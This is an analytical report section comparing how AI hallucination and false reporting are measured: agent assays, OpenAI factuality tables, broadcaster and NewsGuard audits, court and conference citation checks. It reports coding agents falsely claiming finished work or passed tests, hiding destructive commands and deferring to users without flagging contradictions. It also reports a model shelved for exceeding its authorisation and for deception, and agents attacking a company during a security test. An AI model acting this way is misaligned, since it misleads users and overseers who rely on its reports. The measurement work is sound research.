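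### Comparing agents' messages with their actions

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested coding agents from several companies without relying on their reasoning. Each agent received a small collection of program files and a one-line instruction. The files allowed both a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished, and a hidden check recorded which one the agent chose. A program then compared the agent's changes and command log with the agent's written report.

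Parikh tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The harnesses included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each combination ran six scenarios three times, and in 12 of those 18 runs the agent could cut the job short. Most combinations never reported a job as done after cutting it short. Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice.

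These results look much better than those on impossible tasks, but here the agents could complete the work properly, so there was less reason for a false report. The samples are also very small. An agent that gave no false reports in 12 independent runs could still have an underlying rate of up to about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the program's documentation contradicted. Parikh counted how often each agent went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did this in six replies, and neither did Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3, which were run in another harness, OpenCode, for six replies each. Codex did it in all six replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. This suggests that the harness matters, although six replies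 are too few to rule out chance.

An agent that doesn't mention a contradiction may leave the user believing that it checked the claim, even though it never wrote that it did. This differs from making a false statement, but the effect can be just as bad for someone relying on the program.

Parikh's last measure combined false statements with omissions. It counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests had passed when it had run none, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and wrote almost nothing about the changes. Gemini CLI did at least one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. This method can detect false reports that leave no trace in a model's reasoning, but it does not show whether the agent knew they were false.

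### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Press accounts also cited deception in those tests.

The decision came weeks after OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also had a much higher net score than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience. A developer could therefore see factual accuracy rise within a model family and still judge the next model too unreliable in its behavior to release.

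OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that false reports had become more common. Exceeding one's authority and lying about it are separate faults, and the decision does not provide a rate of false reports to compare with GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI had also tightened its checks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test in July, and had begun to require models to pass behavioural tests before its own staff could use them. It may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for faults it would have accepted in an earlier model.

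## Errors in real use: developers' samples, news audits and court filings

Most factual tests use questions that researchers chose because they are hard for models, so the scores do not show how often ordinary users receive false answers. OpenAI has tried to estimate this by checking its models on prompts that resemble ChatGPT conversations. These checks give an error rate because the total number of claims or answers is known. Lists of invented court cases cannot give one, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed and nobody knows how many documents people wrote with the same tools.

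### ChatGPT prompts at the release of GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, with GPT-4o, the model it replaced, and gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version, with o3, which it replaced. All four models answered prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. A grading model, also with web search, identified the factual claims in each answer and checked them for major and minor errors.

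The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is calculated from the number of correct claims and the error rate.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
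| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |

The reasoning version improved more than the fast one. Its share of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its answers contained almost as many correct claims. The fast version's share of wrong claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but its answers contained 13% fewer correct claims. Part of the fall in its errors per answer therefore came from making fewer claims.

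The per-claim error rate counts any error, however small, while the per-answer rate counts only major ones. gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong. If those errors were spread evenly, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so either most of the errors were minor or many fell in the same few answers.

OpenAI asked people to judge the claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This is a reasonable defence of the grader, but it comes from the company whose models were being graded. If the checked claims were typical, the 25% disagreement rate is well above the 4.5% to 12.9% of claims that the grader marked wrong. The exact error rates are therefore uncertain. The ranking of the four models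 is more reliable, provided that the grader makes similar mistakes on all of them.

### How much search contributes

Without search, the difference between GPT-5 and o3 was much smaller on short questions. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 40% wrongly, and a later version of o3 than the one tested in April answered 46% wrongly. That is a relative fall of 13%, compared with 65% on ChatGPT prompts with search. The questions are very different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to search, but the same model may have quite different error rates in ChatGPT and in a program that calls it without search.

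OpenAI also tested long answers, with search on and off, using two public sets of prompts: LongFact, for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects such as people and places, and FActScore, for biographies. The model o3 graded each answer by listing its claims, then searching the web to mark them true, false or unsure in batches of ten. The next table gives the share of wrong claims in answers written without search, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

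| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, and these figures support that claim. But GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning, did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on both parts of LongFact. Much of the improvement over o3 therefore reversed a rise in errors that came with o3. Gpt-5-thinking clearly improved on GPT-4o only on biographies.

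With search on, the error rates on LongFact's questions about objects were 0.8% for GPT-5 and 5.1% for o3, according to a Nature report quoted by Human Progress. On ChatGPT prompts, the same models got a far larger share of claims wrong, 4.5% and 12.7%. A long answer about a well-known person or place is easier to get right because it can include any of many facts about the subject, while users ask for the particular facts they need.

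According to Asai, a researcher quoted in the same report, GPT-5 without internet access invented or muddled half as many citations in literature reviews as GPT-4o did, but still got 39% wrong. A model can therefore have an error rate near 1% on one kind of long answer and a very high one on another.

### Later releases and a changed test

OpenAI published a similar comparison with GPT-5.2, using thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine, a news site, gives these results:

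| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than either. GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's.

The two rates for GPT-5 Thinking do not match the ones OpenAI reported earlier. In August, 4.5% of the model's claims were wrong, four times the share in the later test, while 4.8% of its answers had a major error, about a third lower than in the later test. The model had the same name in both tests, and a change in the model alone is unlikely to explain why one rate fell and the other rose. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divided answers into claims, and any of these changes would mean that the two sets of figures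 should not be plotted as a single trend.

The AI product newsletter writer karozieminski reported from OpenAI's figures that the accuracy of individual claims improved by about 23% from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the chance that an answer contained any mistake fell by only 3%. The two figures differ because GPT-5.5 put more claims into each answer.

A newer model can make fewer errors per claim and still give almost as many faulty answers if it writes more claims per answer. Suppose an older model writes ten claims per answer, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 40% of its answers then contain an error. If a newer model's chance of error per claim is 23% lower, at 3.85%, and it still writes ten claims, the share of faulty answers falls to about 32%. If it writes between twelve and thirteen claims, the share is about 39%. Users would get more correct information from the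 newer model, but they would have nearly as much reason to check each answer.

### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 using conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It has used this method for several recent models because errors are common enough in such conversations to measure without checking a huge number of ordinary ones.

In May 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5.3 Instant. According to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, the company reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged. It also reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims, the figure used in the headline, on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance.

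For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured whether a new answer to a flagged conversation contained any error, and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the two smaller models released later in September, also did substantially better than their predecessors on both. OpenAI warned that it expected error rates to be much higher in these tests than in ordinary use.

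Choosing conversations in this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of prompts wrong, but not the same ones. If a developer keeps only the prompts that the old model got wrong, the new model will fail on about 10% of them, while the old model will probably repeat many of its errors. The new model will look much better, although the two are equally accurate. The bias is smaller if the flagged errors came from models older than both models being compared. OpenAI states only that they came from users of its "prior models", so it is hard to judge how much this matters for Astra.

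A random sample of ordinary conversations would avoid the problem, but it would need to be large, because if one claim in a hundred is wrong, 10,000 claims contain only about 100 errors.

### The fall from 12.2% to 4.2%

The most widely repeated figure about Astra came from a different test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the model's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. A reader would naturally take this rate to mean the share of the model's answers or claims that are false.

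OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the two figures in a table of alignment results, next to tests of whether the model circumvents restrictions. The row is called "Internal hallucination benchmark" and has no further description. Elsewhere the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, such as the tools it can use. The row very probably gives the result of this test, since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2, although OpenAI does not state the connection. If so, the fall concerns a model's claims about its own capabilities, not its knowledge of the world.

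OpenAI also changed the figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from the day it appeared. The early copies gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, while a copy from 5:20 that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the next day. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original version and 4.7 times in the changed one.

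OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. A two-point variation is small relative to a score of 60% but is half of a score of 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's system card gave barely any details of the test and omitted the number of items. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how much of the change was due to chance.

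In an independent test, AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the conditional hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra at maximum effort. This supports the view that Astra is better at declining when it doesn't know the answer. But 51% is about twelve times the 4.2% that is also reported as Astra's hallucination rate.

### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

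Almost every release comes with a claim of some "percent fewer" errors, but multiplying these reductions together could be misleading. The next table lists several, some calculated from the rates above.

| Models compared | Prompts | What counts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 → GPT-5 Thinking | Typical of ChatGPT | Wrong claims | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking → GPT-5.2 Thinking | Typical of ChatGPT | Wrong claims | 47% |
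| GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Wrong claims | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | Flagged by users | Wrong claims | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Wrong claims | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Answers with any error | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Internal benchmark | Probably claims about its own capabilities | 66% |

Together, the falls of 65%, 47%, 23% and 66% would leave about 5% of the original errors (0.35 × 0.53 × 0.77 × 0.34 ≈ 0.05). Since o3's error rate was 12.7%, Astra's would be about 0.6% on ChatGPT prompts.

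That result has no basis, because the chain leaves out the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, when errors increased, and has no figure for the steps from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 or from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. It also takes reductions measured on flagged conversations, and probably on claims about a model's own abilities, and applies them to a rate for ordinary factual claims.

Results from two tests are hard to combine even when the tests share a model, because the measured reduction in errors depends on the prompts as much as on the models. GPT-5 Thinking made 65% fewer wrong claims than o3 on ChatGPT prompts, but 84% fewer on LongFact's questions about objects, with search enabled.

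According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 Thinking made far fewer errors than o3 on typical prompts, and later models mostly improved on the ones before them, with GPT-5.1 an exception. The cumulative improvement since GPT-5 is unknown.

### Journalists' checks of news answers

News questions are hard for an assistant with search because the facts change and the answer depends on which pages it finds. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context.

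They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Some answers had both kinds of problem.

An answer could be true in every detail and still fail because it attributed a claim to a broadcaster that had not reported it, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, yet Google's models were among the most knowledgeable on closed-book tests. The 20% figure for accuracy problems is closer to what other tests measure as hallucination, though it also includes out-of-date answers.

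This figure is close to the share of GPT-4o and o3 answers in which OpenAI found a major error. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the broadcasters asked only about news and used human judges with their own standards. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 appeared, so the study does not test the improvement that OpenAI reported in August.

The study's strength is that it tests the products people actually use, in many languages, with judges who know the subject. Because it tests whole products, it can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the search engine, the instructions the company adds and the news sites the assistant can read. The judges also worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and broadcasters have an interest in the outcome of the dispute over that use.

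### Fewer refusals and more repeated falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly tested whether chatbots pass on false claims circulating online. In each audit, it takes ten such claims and writes three prompts for each. One asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a user who wants to spread it. With ten chatbots, that makes 300 answers.

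Its results for August 2025 looked like a sharp decline in reliability over one year:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots repeated falsehoods almost twice as often, but they also corrected them more often, because they no longer declined to answer. In 2024 they repeated the false claim in response to 18% of all prompts, or 26% of the prompts they answered (18 of every 69). If they had answered every prompt with the same reliability, the overall rate would have been 26%. By this estimate, about half of the rise from 18% to 35% came from answering more prompts and the rest from answering them less reliably.

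The estimate assumes that the prompts the chatbots declined were no harder than the others. That is doubtful, because many chatbots in 2024 would not discuss very recent events, which also have the fewest reliable reports. If the declined prompts were harder, answering more of them would explain more of the rise than estimated.

NewsGuard blamed web search for much of the problem. Chatbots that used to reply that their information ended on a certain date could now search for an answer, and sometimes took it from a site made to spread propaganda. This error comes from choosing a bad source rather than inventing a fact from memory, so it would not appear in a closed-book test, and a model with more factual knowledge might still make it.

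The audits are less useful for comparing individual chatbots. Each chatbot gives only 30 answers, so one answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. The false claims also change from one audit to the next, and some may be easier to recognise than others. A third of the prompts come from a user who wants the falsehood, so the overall rate is higher than it would be for a person asking a neutral question.

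### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, later began a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on material that an AI system had invented. By the end of 2025, the database held more than 500 cases from many countries, and new ones were arriving every day.

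The database is good evidence that invented cases continue to reach courts years after the problem became well known. It cannot show whether newer models invent them more often. For a case to appear in it, somebody has to use a model, the model has to invent something, the user has to file it without checking, and a judge or opponent has to notice:

Recorded cases = documents written with AI × share containing an invention × share filed unchecked × share noticed and recorded

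The figures in the next table are made up to show how the parts interact.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Containing an invented case | 4% | 1% |
| Of those, filed unchecked | 50% | 60% |
| Of those, noticed and recorded | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 600 |

In this example the models' error rate falls from 4% to 1%, yet recorded cases rise sixfold. This is because use has grown tenfold, users check a little less, perhaps because the tool is usually right, and courts have learned to look for errors. If the error rate had stayed at 4%, there would have been 2,400 cases.

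The real values are unknown, so the rising count is compatible with models improving, staying the same or getting worse. Court decisions often don't name the tool, let alone the version, and a decision may come months after the filing. A case recorded in 2026 could involve a free chatbot running a much older model. Many of the people in the database also had no lawyer and were less able than a professional to recognise a false citation.

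### Invented references in conference papers

Error rates are easier to estimate for conference papers, because anyone can count the papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It reported at least 100 invented references across about 50 papers, roughly 1% of those checked.

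This is a rate for papers, not for models. If each paper had 50 references, which is only a guess, about 0.04% of all references would be invented. But authors found most of those references without a language model, and may have removed other invented ones before submitting. To calculate how often models invent references, one would need to know how many references the models suggested.

The check does show that invented references got past both authors and reviewers at a conference where both know language models well. GPTZero found them by comparing each reference with published work, and a journal or court could do the same before accepting a document. The number of invented references that get published could then fall sharply without any change in the models.

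Yin's far larger estimate for scientific papers from 2025 has the same limit. It measures how much false material entered the literature, not how often models invent references.

### What each measurement depends on

Only tests that give two models the same prompts can show that a change in errors comes from the models. The other measurements cover a product or a whole process involving people and tools, and a change in any part of it can affect the result.

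| Measurement | What it can show about models | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's typical prompts | Whether one model makes fewer false claims than another | Search, the number of claims per answer, the grader |
| Conversations flagged by users | Whether a new model avoids errors that older ones made | The choice of conversations in which older models failed |
| The broadcasters' study | Little about a model apart from its product | Search, access to news sites, rules on sourcing |
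| NewsGuard's audits | How readily chatbots repeat a known falsehood | Refusals, search results, the false claims chosen |
| Charlotin's database | That models in use still invent court cases | Number of users, checking before filing, detection by courts |
| Checks of conference papers | That models in use still invent references | How authors use models, checking by authors and reviewers |
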